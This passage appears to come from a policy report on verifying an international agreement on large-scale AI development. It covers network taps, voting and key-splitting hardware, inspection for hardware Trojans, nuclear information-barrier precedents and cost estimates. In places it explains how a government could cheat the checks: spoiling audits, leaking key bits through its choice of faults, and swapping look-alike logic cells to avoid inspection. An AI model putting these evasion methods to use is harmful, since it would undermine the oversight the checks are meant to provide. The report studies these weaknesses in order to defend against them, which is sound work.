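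Each party therefore needs a device it trusts and a rule under which other devices cannot outvote it. With taps, each government can draw its own conclusion without a vote. The auditing room needs a joint rule, because the prover must control what leaves the room. Cankaya chooses matching as that rule. A guarantee processor is the hardest case, because a mismatch between the paired processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could also stop the prover's work.

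### Deliberate false alarms

Matching lets every party raise a false alarm. China might make its own cluster disagree when an audit is about to expose a forbidden job. The United States might make its cluster disagree to cast suspicion on China or leak information about what the cluster has read.

Cankaya points out that a mismatch could result from cheating, a mistake in the screening software or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. Cheating becomes safer if governments treat every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement could quickly collapse if they treat each one as a violation.

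If the clusters disagree, inspectors can repeat the audit. The stored records must still match their original hashes, so the clusters can run the same job again. A temporary glitch should disappear on the second attempt. If the disagreement remains, inspectors could swap in new devices from the same sources and take the old ones to a laboratory. A third cluster can help show which device differs from the others, but that device may be the only one that has not been compromised.

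The agreed limit on faults that Cankaya recommends would also help. Suppose the room runs 300 audits a day and honest clusters disagree by accident once in 10,000 audits. They would average 0.9 accidental faults in a 30-day month and exceed four about once in 36 years, so a limit of four a month would rarely lead to an unnecessary investigation.

Such a limit would make large-scale cheating hard to hide. If 1% of China's jobs broke the rules, about 90 of the month's 9,000 audits would select one, and China could spoil only four without exceeding the limit. It might still hide violations that made up less than about 0.04% of its jobs. Requiring the clusters to repeat each spoiled audit would make these violations harder to hide too, because China would have to spoil each repeat, and that would count as another fault toward the limit.

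The same limit is less effective against leaks. An American cluster could send a message by choosing which audits to spoil. Four faults among a month's 9,000 audits can carry about 48 bits, so a 128-bit encryption key could leak in three months. If the room released only one combined result a day, the cluster could choose only among 30 days, and the four faults would carry about 15 bits. The prover should insist on combined results as well as a limit on faults.

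### A processor built around a vote

The most direct hardware test of voting comes from Australia's defence research organisation. *SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) describes a computer designed to keep working when some of its processors contain hardware Trojans. Three processors run the same program, and a small trusted circuit between them and the memory allows a read or write only if at least two processors make the same request.

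The design also limits what each processor can learn by moving the program between ten groups of three processors, so that each handles only fragments of it. In a test with a 128-bit encryption key, no processor could access more than 32 bits of the key at once. Moving the program made it about 2.3 times slower, while voting alone did not slow it down.

Beaumont and colleagues imitated Trojans by forcing processors to misbehave. When one of the three processors made a false request, the other two outvoted it and the program continued correctly. When all three made different requests, the system reset. But when two made the same false request, as processors from colluding sources could, the request won the vote and went through.

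The prototype did not test whether using different makers provides protection. Its 30 processors were identical copies of one design on a single FPGA, and none contained a real Trojan. The design also depended on a trustworthy voting circuit and did not protect the memory against Trojans. The voting circuit was less than half the size of one processor, which would make it easier to inspect, but two rival governments would still have to agree on who makes it.

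### Splitting a key between makers

Secret keys need a different approach, because if three chips each held a complete copy of the same signing key, any one of them could leak it. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built Myst (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017), a system that splits the key so that no chip ever holds all of it.

Each chip generates a secret random number, *x*₁, *x*₂ or *x*₃. The private key is the sum of the three, but nobody adds them up. Each chip also calculates a public value, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ or *Y*₃, by multiplying a fixed point on an elliptic curve by its secret number, which is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The public key is the sum of these values. As with the random numbers in the Secure Gateway Device, each chip commits to its value before receiving the others, so a corrupt chip can't choose its value to produce a public key whose private key it already has.

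To sign a message, each chip makes a partial signature with its own secret number, and an ordinary computer combines the three. An attacker needs all three secret numbers to forge a signature. If each chip has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the key has a 99.9% chance of being safe (1 − 0.1³). One chip with a poor random number generator doesn't make the key predictable, because the sum of the secret numbers stays unpredictable as long as another chip's number is random.

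The key can stay secure even if every chip is corrupt, provided the attackers don't all cooperate. If the US government controls one chip and the Chinese government controls another, neither can forge a signature alone. Their rivalry makes the key safer, just as the alliance made the result less trustworthy in the vote between two allies and a rival.

The prototype had 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three from different manufacturers. A signature took about half a second, regardless of how many chips shared the key. That would be fast enough for the example tap, which signs one combined hash each second. Together, the 40 groups could produce 77 signatures a second.

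Any one chip can still stop its group from signing. The extra groups keep the system running when a chip wears out, but every group contained the same three makes of chip, so a malicious manufacturer could stop all 40. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this risk because a failure to sign is easier to notice than a leak. They also describe versions in which only some of the chips have to take part. If any two of the three chips could sign, a single chip could no longer block a signature, but two colluding manufacturers could forge one.

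The experiment used commercial chips and did not test one with a real Trojan. It also relied on a trusted operator to choose the chips and on trusted software, which could be a shared cause of failure. More importantly for verification, Myst protects the key but does not check whether the signed message is true. If an attacker took over the computer that sends the chips their requests, three uncompromised chips would sign a false hash.

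### How many sources to use

The minimum is one source for each party that refuses to rely on another party's device. An agreement between the United States and China would need two, and the example tap needs three because the European bloc also wants its own.

Beyond this minimum, an extra source is probably most useful inside a bloc. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 5% chance that China has corrupted the American tap. If it adds a second tap from another American or allied supplier, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.25% if the risks are independent, or about 0.7% if a tenth of the risk is common to both. American officials could compare the two taps privately, so the extra tap would not give another government a veto.

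The same reasoning applies to keys. The United States could split its tap's signing key between two makers it trusts, but it should not give a share to a Chinese chip, which could block the signature. Splitting a key between rivals works better for actions that should require both governments' consent, such as changing the rules that a guarantee processor enforces.

The available light also limits the number of taps. If each of the three blocs fitted two taps to a link, six taps would share the 10% of the light that the first splitter diverts, so each would get about 1.7% of the original light instead of 3%. A bloc could instead connect both of its hashing chips to one optical receiver, but a flaw in that receiver would then affect both chips.

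## Checking what the factories deliver

Extra sources of hardware help only if the factories deliver what the blocs approved. Nobody has yet inspected a batch of AI verification hardware, but researchers have tested inspection methods on other chips, and governments have worked on a similar problem in nuclear arms control since about 1990.

### What inspectors are looking for

A hardware Trojan can disable a chip, leak the data it handles or make it report falsely. Some Trojans are always active, while others stay dormant until triggered, for example by a particular value in the data. An attacker might add or replace logic on the chip, or change the electrical properties of the silicon without altering any visible shape. Added logic is usually the easiest to find. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards institute NIST, places the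 risk of Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single employee with access to the layout files could carry out the attack by swapping a few pieces of logic, and honest colleagues would then manufacture the altered design without noticing.

The number of chips inspectors need to test depends on how many an attacker would alter. Factories print chips through masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer, so a change to the masks affects every chip made with them. To alter only ten chips, an attacker would need to use separate masks or swap in different chips later, for instance during packaging. A few samples can expose altered masks, but finding ten swapped chips in a large batch is much harder.

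### From the design file to the data centre

Aarne and Petrie propose a series of checks for guarantee processors, and most of them would also work for the 1,000 American taps in the example. The checks start with the layout file. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated file transfers, strict access controls and a log of every change. These measures should expose a file that someone altered on its way to the factory, but they can't stop an insider who changes the pattern after the last check.

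Aarne and Petrie propose locking the machines to the approved design during production where possible, so that making anything else would require permission from an international body's representative. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc could keep one person on site. The factory would screen its staff for links to intelligence agencies. Observers could notice an unscheduled production run or an unexplained set of masks, but they could not see a change a few dozen nanometres wide, so making a slightly altered design would look like normal production.

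Someone other than the manufacturer would then test every chip. Factories already test for accidental defects, often with a scan chain, which is a built-in path through the registers that hold small amounts of data inside the chip. The tester loads a pattern, lets the logic run and reads back the result. This catches broken chips and some always-active Trojans, but it rarely catches dormant ones. A 64-bit trigger has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A Trojan could also include circuitry that detects a scan and returns the correct answers until the scan ends.

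The tester might be working with the factory, so Aarne and Petrie would assign chips to test sites at random. If one of three sites is corrupt, the chance that ten altered chips all go there is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Random assignment helps only if the honest sites can recognise an altered chip, so it adds little protection against a Trojan that no electrical test would trigger.

Assigning finished taps to customers at random makes it harder to exploit a small number of altered ones. Suppose an attacker has ten altered taps among the 1,000 and wants to hide a job whose traffic crosses ten particular links. Each link has a 1% chance of receiving an altered tap, and the attacker needs all ten. The two sides would have to run the draw jointly, as with the random numbers in the Secure Gateway Device. The draw doesn't help if all 1,000 taps are altered, but then destroying even one could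 reveal the problem.

Flashbots suggests several checks on the testers. A second tester examines every chip that fails, and some of the chips that pass are tested again. The organisers also record the identities of some chips that should fail and mix them in with the rest. The blocs could then measure how often their testers detect an altered chip, at least for the kinds of alteration included in the planted chips.

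Tamper-evident packaging protects the devices on the way to the data centre, though even a perfect seal only shows that nobody opened the package after it was sealed. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American hardware engineer, notes in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that most holograms and serial numbers are easy to copy, and that parcel tracking is too infrequent to rule out a diversion. Seals that contain random patterns of glitter or paper fibre are much harder to forge, because the recipient can compare them with photographs taken before dispatch. But few firms use them, and there are no standard tools for checking them.

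### How many devices to destroy

As a final check, Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Testers would feed these devices unusual inputs and try to open them to see whether the tamper response works. They would then take some of the chips apart and photograph the circuits in detail.

Suppose *n* devices have been altered, inspectors sample a share *s* of all devices, and an inspection recognises an altered device with probability *d*. Inspectors then catch each altered device with probability *sd*. If the inspections are independent, their chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for sampling AI jobs.

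| Altered devices | Share sampled | Chance of recognising an altered device | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 95% |

In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie give this formula for perfect recognition, along with the 63% figure, but they mislabel it as the chance of sampling none of the altered devices, when it is the chance of sampling at least one.

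Sampling one device in 1,000 works much better for a guarantee processor made in the millions than for the taps, because the American bloc would test only one of its 1,000 taps. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered taps and still have 1,000 left to install, the bloc would need to order about 1,350 and destroy 350. Sampling chips before assembly could reduce the waste, but it would miss a swap made during assembly.

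Aarne and Petrie think their combined checks would make it extremely difficult to compromise even a small number of chips. That claim depends on the checks other than sampling, because sampling is unlikely to catch a small number of altered devices. With one altered device, the chance of detection is *sd*, so reaching 95% would mean destroying at least 95% of the devices. They also note that an attacker would have to compromise many chips to get around limits on large-scale AI development, but might need only one to steal a powerful model. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against widespread cheating, but the prover should rely on its own gateway to stop leaks.

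If the attacker changed the masks, every chip is altered, so the sample can be tiny. If each inspection independently had a 50% chance of recognizing the Trojan, inspecting five chips would give a 97% chance of detection. But the inspections may not be independent, because if a Trojan doesn't show up in a certain kind of image, photographing more chips the same way won't help.

A laboratory that finds something wrong with a chip may have trouble proving it. Flashbots notes that images from a destructive inspection are hard to tie to a particular chip, so a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer. Nobody can repeat the inspection, because it destroys the chip. If the agreement is between rivals, both sides would be wise to watch each chip from the random draw to the final photograph.

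### What electron microscopes can find

The best public evidence on recognising an altered chip comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four real chips made on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team made ten random changes to the design data for each chip, and another team had to find them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they altered the designs, which produces the same kind of mismatch between a chip and its design data.

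The searchers milled and etched the silicon off the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared every logic cell, a small standard block that performs one operation, with the cell specified in the design.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
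| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

They found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, but all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which was made with the process proposed for the example tap. The experiment suggests that a single replaced cell on such a chip would be detected about 50% of the time, although six replacements are too few for a reliable estimate. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, so a cleaner laboratory would reduce them.

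The chips were also small, with just under one square millimetre examined on the 28-nanometre chip. If imaging time grows in proportion to area, a 50-square-millimetre chip would occupy the same microscope for about 11 weeks, which is a strong reason to keep the trusted chips small.

In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to study whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Their improved software found all 40 changes, but they found that some cells with different functions look identical or nearly identical in these images. The 28-nanometre process had five pairs that their method could not tell apart. In a simulated design, they showed that swapping a few such cells could defeat a processor's access controls without a visible trace. For a Trojan of this kind, *d* is close to zero, and even destroying half the batch would probably not reveal it.

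A chip designer can avoid these cells. If the approved design contains none of them, any that appear in the images must be alterations. Excluding all five pairs from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The blocs could easily require this for a custom hashing chip, but not for an existing FPGA, because its maker has already chosen the cells.

The study covered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. This inspection might also miss a factory's changes to the silicon's electrical properties. More sensitive imaging can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult.

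### Infrared inspection

Destructive imaging never examines the chip a customer will use. X-ray methods can image a chip in fine detail without destroying it, but the sharpest ones need a particle accelerator. Huang (2023) introduced a much cheaper method that uses infrared light. Silicon is transparent at wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip. An automated version images each square millimetre in seconds and a whole chip in minutes.

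The light's wavelength limits the detail in the images. Huang's images of a 130-nanometre chip are sharp enough that counting all the logic gates looks feasible. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate can be only a few pixels wide, and extra logic smaller than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) could go unnoticed. Polishing that chip's rough back would sharpen the images. The method shows very little of the upper wiring on either chip.

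Huang therefore combines infrared imaging with scan chains. A Trojan needs extra logic to give correct answers during a scan, and the infrared image limits how much extra logic an attacker can hide. Neither check is strong alone, but together they make a Trojan much harder to hide. The safety margin is still small at 22 nanometres. Flashbots estimates that recognising a 64-bit trigger takes more than 100 gates, which is roughly the amount of logic that the image might miss. Huang suggests more demanding scans to force a Trojan to be larger, but nobody has yet proved how large it would have to be.

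The method also conflicts with other security measures. The back of the chip must be exposed, which rules out some protective coatings, and attackers can use a scan chain to read a chip's secrets. Inspectors could address this by checking the key-storage chip before it generates a key, then permanently disabling its scan chain and sealing the chip while both sides watch. Chipmakers would also have to share their test patterns, which they normally keep secret. In a December 2024 talk at the CCC, a hacker congress, Huang said the method was "not a panacea".

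For the taps, infrared inspection would be most useful for catching swapped chips. The bloc could inspect every tap, so *s* would be 100%. Even if inspection detected only a quarter of swapped chips, it would have a 94% chance of catching at least one out of ten swapped chips. To match that with destructive testing, the bloc would have to destroy about a quarter of its taps, even if the tests detected every swapped chip in the sample.

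### Matching the checks to the chip

Ilhan and colleagues reviewed the existing countermeasures, from design through manufacturing, and concluded that no single technique provides enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with stricter checks for more important chips. They also propose neutral organisations to do the verifying, and ways for companies to share the necessary data without revealing their secrets. This is a proposed framework, and no such organisation yet certifies chips for rival governments.

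In the example tap, the hashing chip and the key-storage chip should get every check, because a flaw in either could make the evidence false. Transceivers need less inspection as long as the prover filters everything that leaves its building. The fast processors in the auditing room don't need imaging to guard against false results, because small trusted devices check their output, but keeping the processors isolated still matters.

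Dorschel and colleagues advise protecting the files and avoiding look-alike cells first, since both are cheap. Electrical tests come next, followed by electron microscopy where the stakes justify it. Spending the whole inspection budget on microscopy would leave easier routes of attack open.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control has a close equivalent of the tap. A treaty might require a country to prove that an object is a real warhead before dismantling it. The object's radiation would help prove this but would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design, so engineers have tried to build an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that it can't fake a pass. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, said in Princeton Engineering's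 *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007. They agreed on a design and built a prototype in each country from simple, modular, commercially available components (Hoibraten, 2011). The first version detected radioactive cobalt as a stand-in for weapons material. A later version used a basic 8-bit processor to measure the ratio of two kinds of plutonium, and the partners published the software and circuit diagrams. Norwegian researchers have since tested the measuring method on spent reactor fuel (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*).

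The project showed that a country with nuclear weapons and one without them could design and build a measuring device together. But Britain and Norway are allies, so working together was easier for them than it would be for the United States and China. The project also did not establish whether either country could trust the commercial chips in the device.

Nuclear specialists have also proposed letting inspectors choose at random among identical units. The host examines several copies of a jointly developed device and approves them. The inspectors then pick one copy to use and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The rest stay under joint seal as spares. The host can't predict which copy will be used, so tampering with any of them is risky.

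The protection depends on how many copies the inspectors take home to dismantle. Suppose there are ten copies, and dismantling a tampered copy always reveals the tampering. If the inspectors use one copy and take one home, a host that tampers with five has a 28% chance of success, meaning that the inspectors use a tampered copy and dismantle a good one. If they take four home, the host does best by tampering with two, and its chance of success falls to 11%.

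The choice has to come before the device measures anything secret. Afterwards, the host will not want inspectors to take the device away, in case it has stored some of the data. Taps and auditing clusters would have the same problem, because they handle the prover's secrets. Inspectors could freely take unused copies home, but the prover might insist on destroying any device that had been in service, which would also destroy any evidence of tampering.

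Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, because its processor was too old and simple to be suspicious. The processor, a 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt its full circuit, so both sides could study every transistor. It is also very unlikely that anyone in the 1970s hid a flaw in it to defeat a warhead inspection decades later.

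The old computer was fast enough to detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes. It recorded about 262,000 bursts of radiation, sorted them into 12 energy ranges and compared the totals with a stored reference. The test used laboratory sources and a mock warhead. The device also needed two newly designed circuit cards. The researchers suggest replacing a ready-made power module on one of the cards with simpler parts.

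A 6502 could not keep up with a data link. The prototype needed about 50 microseconds to record each burst of radiation, and in that time a tap on a full 100-gigabit link might receive more than 3,000 packets in each direction. But a buyer could look for old stock of FPGAs, since those made before anyone proposed AI verification are unlikely to contain a Trojan designed to defeat it. They could still contain a general-purpose back door, and someone might have tampered with them in storage.

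Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that almost thirty years of work had produced no information barrier that satisfied both sides. Many earlier devices used commercial processors, and some ran Windows, so neither side could examine everything inside. Both the host and the inspectors also wanted to be the last to handle the device. Cankaya's tap design avoids part of this problem, because each government only has to trust its own chips and can check the hashes against its own copy. Warhead inspectors can't have a copy of the measurements, so they have to trust the device.

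### Three versions need three inspection programmes

Nuclear specialists also developed rules for making equipment easy to inspect. Geelhood (2001) recommends choosing simple components, laying them out for easy examination, disabling unused hardware, and using identical modules throughout. The last rule conflicts with using different chips to avoid common-cause failure.

If each of the three blocs makes its own hashing chip, inspectors need three reference designs. A photograph of the American chip can't show whether the Chinese one is correct, because the two have different layouts and cells even if they calculate the same hash. Comparing chips from the same factory would expose a few altered chips, but not a Trojan present in all of them. Inspectors therefore need test patterns for each version and an approved layout that someone has traced back to the reviewed design.

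Inspectors also have to adjust their method for each factory. In Puschner and colleagues' experiment, false alarms ranged from 6 on the 65-nanometre chip to 360 on the 28-nanometre one. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of indistinguishable cells in the 28-nanometre process, one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres, and none at 65. A laboratory that had learned to inspect one bloc's chips would have to repeat much of that work for another's.

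Inspectors also can't combine samples from different versions. Suppose the blocs want a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of the taps have been altered, and that inspection always recognises an altered one. With 3,000 identical taps, 30 would be altered, and inspectors would need to destroy about 285. With three versions of 1,000 each, they would need to destroy about 259 of each version to have the same chance for each, or 777 in total.

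Three versions could require nine inspection programmes if each of three blocs insisted on inspecting every version. Parallel taps make this mostly unnecessary, because each bloc relies on its own taps for evidence and can contain the others' taps in its data centres. The blocs would need a shared inspection programme mainly for parts they all rely on, such as a jointly designed guarantee processor.

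Rival blocs might still share some of the work. Machine learning could help spot altered cells, but *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that a single organisation struggles to collect enough images to train a good model. The paper examines federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without handing over their raw data. However, one bloc could train the shared model to overlook its own Trojans, so each bloc should keep a separate detector for the chips it depends on most.

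Tests of the taps' behaviour are much easier to share. All three versions should produce the same hash from the same traffic, so the blocs can use one set of test messages for every factory's output. They could also keep sending randomly chosen test messages after installation, so that a Trojan could not avoid the tests by staying inactive until the tap was installed.

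## What spreading manufacture costs and how long it takes

Building three versions of the example tap would cost about three times as much as building one. Even so, the taps would add only about 1% to the price of the AI hardware they monitor. Paying people to maintain and guard the taps could easily cost more than the taps themselves. Nobody has yet bought such equipment, so these estimates combine published prices with assumptions.

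### Why small orders are expensive

Designing a chip costs the same whether the factory then makes a thousand or a million. *Mozart* (2025), a proposal for assembling custom AI chips from a common stock of chiplets, uses the standard formula:

unit cost = production cost per unit + (fixed cost ÷ number of units)

The fixed cost includes masks, licences for other firms' circuits, design software, test equipment and prototypes. For a small order, it can far exceed the cost of production.

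A set of masks for a 28-nanometre chip costs about $2 million to $3 million, according to *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025). That is about $2.50 each when spread over a million chips, but about $2,500 each over the 1,000 taps that each bloc needs. The same paper prices a 28-nanometre wafer at $4,500, and one wafer has room for about 1,300 hashing chips of 50 square millimetres. A single wafer could supply almost a whole bloc's order for roughly one five-hundredth of the price of the masks.

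Masks for newer processes cost far more. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* gives older estimates of more than $10 million for a 7-nanometre chip and about $40 million for a 3-nanometre one. If three blocs each designed a 3-nanometre chip, together they would spend about $120 million on masks alone, which is another reason to keep the tap simple enough for mature processes.

### The example taps

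If designing and tooling one version of the tap costs $5 million and each unit then costs $2,000 to make, one source could supply all 1,000 links for $7 million. With three versions, each bloc pays for its own design, and the assumed unit cost rises to $2,300 because the blocs can't always buy from the cheapest supplier. Three designs and 3,000 units then cost $21.9 million. If the taps monitor a $3 billion AI cluster, they add 0.23% to its price with one source and 0.73% with three.

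Two-thirds of the extra $14.9 million pays for the two additional designs. If each link needed only one tap and the blocs split the links among themselves, three versions would still cost $17.3 million.

Published prices for parts are higher than those assumed here. Cankaya's April 2026 estimate allows $5,000 for a mid-range FPGA and $450 for a fast transceiver. Parts for a tap with one FPGA and two transceivers would cost $5,900, which raises the totals to $10.9 million for one source and $32.7 million for three, or 0.36% and 1.09% of the cluster's cost. These prices are for 400-gigabit links, so they probably overstate the cost of a 100-gigabit tap, but they leave out the circuit board, the key-storage chip and assembly.

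The example may also have far too many links. Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs exchanges only about 600 gigabits a second with the outside world, which would fit on six 100-gigabit links. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion price of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Three designs at $5 million each would then cost 17 times as much as the parts.

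Taps inside the data centre cost more because they handle much more traffic. The same note estimates that taps on the storage network would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost, and taps on the optical links between AI chips 0.2% to 1.5%. If three versions tripled these costs, the total would be 1.5% to 6%.

### A custom chip instead of an FPGA

A custom chip has a higher fixed cost than an FPGA but costs less per unit to produce. The University of Cambridge's *ASIC Costs*, an older teaching example, gives these fixed costs for a 45-nanometre chip: $1.25 million for hardware engineers, $4 million for software engineers and $3 million for masks. Staff account for almost two-thirds of the $8.25 million total.

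If each bloc added $8.25 million to its $5 million design budget and replaced the $5,000 FPGA with a $100 custom chip, three versions would cost about $42.8 million, or 1.4% of the cluster's cost. The FPGA taps would cost $32.7 million. But a chip that only hashes needs little software, so leaving out the software engineers would reduce the custom-chip total to about $30.8 million, slightly less than with FPGAs.

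At 1,000 taps per version, FPGAs and custom chips cost about the same if FPGAs are as expensive as Cankaya allows. If a complete tap costs only $2,000, as in the first calculation, the FPGA is much cheaper. An agreement covering several clusters would favour the custom chip by spreading its fixed cost over more units.

An error in a custom chip can mean buying new masks and waiting months for new chips, whereas engineers can load a corrected design into an FPGA within minutes. Some foundries let customers share a set of masks for small orders. According to the trade site AnySilicon, sharing masks can suit a first 28-nanometre chip if the design is already very stable, but it makes the schedule riskier.

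### The cost of qualifying another factory

A second factory can't reuse the first one's masks. Each factory has its own design rules and logic cells, so engineers have to redo the layout, buy new masks and test the result. A second source for a custom chip therefore costs nearly as much to set up as the first.

The car industry's standard for chips, AEC-Q100, gives a sense of the testing involved. One of its tests runs 77 chips from each of three production lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and none of the 231 chips may fail. Three lots would be excessive for a tap whose whole order fits on one or two wafers, so the blocs would need a standard designed for small orders.

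Production costs also differ between countries. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factories would cost 5% to 20% more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). A year later, the Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee put the difference at 20% to 50%, depending on subsidies and tax credits, according to 段's *台積電赴美代價浮現！晶片成本恐高出台灣50% 毛利率承壓*.

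TSMC's finance chief expected new overseas factories to lower the company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The margin was 67.7% at the time. Because the margin is an average over everything TSMC sells, we can't tell from it how much more an individual chip costs.

Such cost differences hardly matter for taps. If every FPGA cost 50% more, the three versions would cost $40.2 million instead of $32.7 million, or 1.3% of the cluster's cost. A 50% increase in the price of a $100 custom chip would add only $150,000 in total.

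Making every kind of chip in every region would be a far larger project. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that full self-sufficiency in each region would take at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The estimate predates most of the recent factory-building, and TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had since grown to $265 billion by July 2026. The estimate also included the most advanced chips, which the taps don't need.

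### Inspection, installation and upkeep

The table adds these costs to the cost of the FPGA taps at Cankaya's prices. It assumes that each bloc destroys 350 taps to look for tampering, that installation costs $500 a tap, and that ten engineers, each costing $250,000 a year, support each version for five years.

Two other rows draw on published prices. MIRI estimates that materials for shielded enclosures cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of AI chips, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price, and the table uses the middle of that range. The row for the auditing room includes one rack per version at $3 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that a rack-scale AI system can cost more than that.

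| Cost | One source | Three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Design and tooling | $5.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Parts for the installed taps | $5.9 million | $17.7 million |
| Taps destroyed in inspection | $2.1 million | $6.2 million |
| Installation and enclosures | $9.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Auditing racks | $3.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Engineers for five years | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
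| Total | $38.0 million | $95.9 million |
| Share of a $3 billion cluster | 1.3% | 3.2% |

Engineers are the largest cost in both columns, but the same engineers and designers can serve many data centres. If the agreement covered ten such clusters and the other costs grew tenfold, the total would fall to 0.7% of the hardware cost with one source and 1.6% with three.

The table leaves out guards and inspections of the AI hardware itself, which cost about the same however many versions there are. MIRI expects these to matter more than the materials for the enclosures. Taking apart ten racks at $4 million each could destroy $40 million of equipment. Staffing ten guard posts around the clock would take about 50 people, which would cost $25 million over five years at an assumed $100,000 a year each. With both included, the system would cost 3.4% of the cluster's cost with one source and 5.4% with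 three.

Breakdowns could be expensive too, because the Secure Gateway Device sits in the path of the traffic, and if it fails, the computers behind it lose their connection. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs can earn about $100,000 a day, far more than the price of a tap. A tap that only reads a copy of the traffic can fail without stopping any work.

### How much governments might accept

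In June 2026, Cankaya suggested that the whole system should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The April note set the upper limit at 5%. These limits are guesses about what governments and companies would accept, and no negotiation has tested them. Cankaya adds that much higher costs would be worth paying to avoid a catastrophe.

In the example, the three versions of the tap meet the 1% target at the assumed prices and just miss it at Cankaya's prices. The full system, at 5.4%, stays within the 10% limit but slightly exceeds the earlier 5% limit. Even with a single source, the full system would miss the 1% target unless the blocs also spread the fixed costs over more clusters or spent less on guards and destructive inspections.

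Spreading production would cost more for guarantee processors than for the tap system, because each processor serves only one or a few AI chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that using redundant processors from rival blocs might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% without making the proposal unworkable. On a $3 billion cluster, that adds $150 million, about two and a half times the added cost for the tap system. Larger orders would save less than they would for the tap system, since most of the expense would recur with every AI chip.

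### What happened at ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is the best-known case of rivals manufacturing one machine together. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly finished parts instead of money, so that each member's own industry gets work and experience.

The vacuum vessel of the ITER reactor consists of nine steel sectors, each weighing about 440 tonnes. South Korea is responsible for four and Europe for five. The edges of the first South Korean sectors deviated from the design, so workers could not weld them together as planned. In 2022, ITER also disclosed corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields that surround the vessel. In 2023, workers had to lift out an installed section of the reactor for repairs.

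ITER is many years late. In 2010, it planned to start the machine in 2019. It later moved the date to 2025, and in 2024 it announced that research would begin in 2034, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion. A decade later, ITER's own estimate was about €20 billion. The true total is hard to calculate because each member pays its own manufacturers and doesn't have to publish what they charge.

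Many of the causes of ITER's problems would not affect a network tap, which can go back to its maker if it is faulty. ITER is the first machine of its kind, it needs a nuclear licence, and its enormous parts come from different countries and have to fit together within millimetres. The pandemic also disrupted production.

Each member of ITER, the international fusion project, runs its own agency with its own budget and contracts. For years, the central organisation had little power to make these agencies accept design changes. In 2015, the members gave ITER's director-general more authority and a reserve fund to pay for changes. A verification agreement would need a similar fund, because one bloc might otherwise refuse to pay for a change that mainly helped another.

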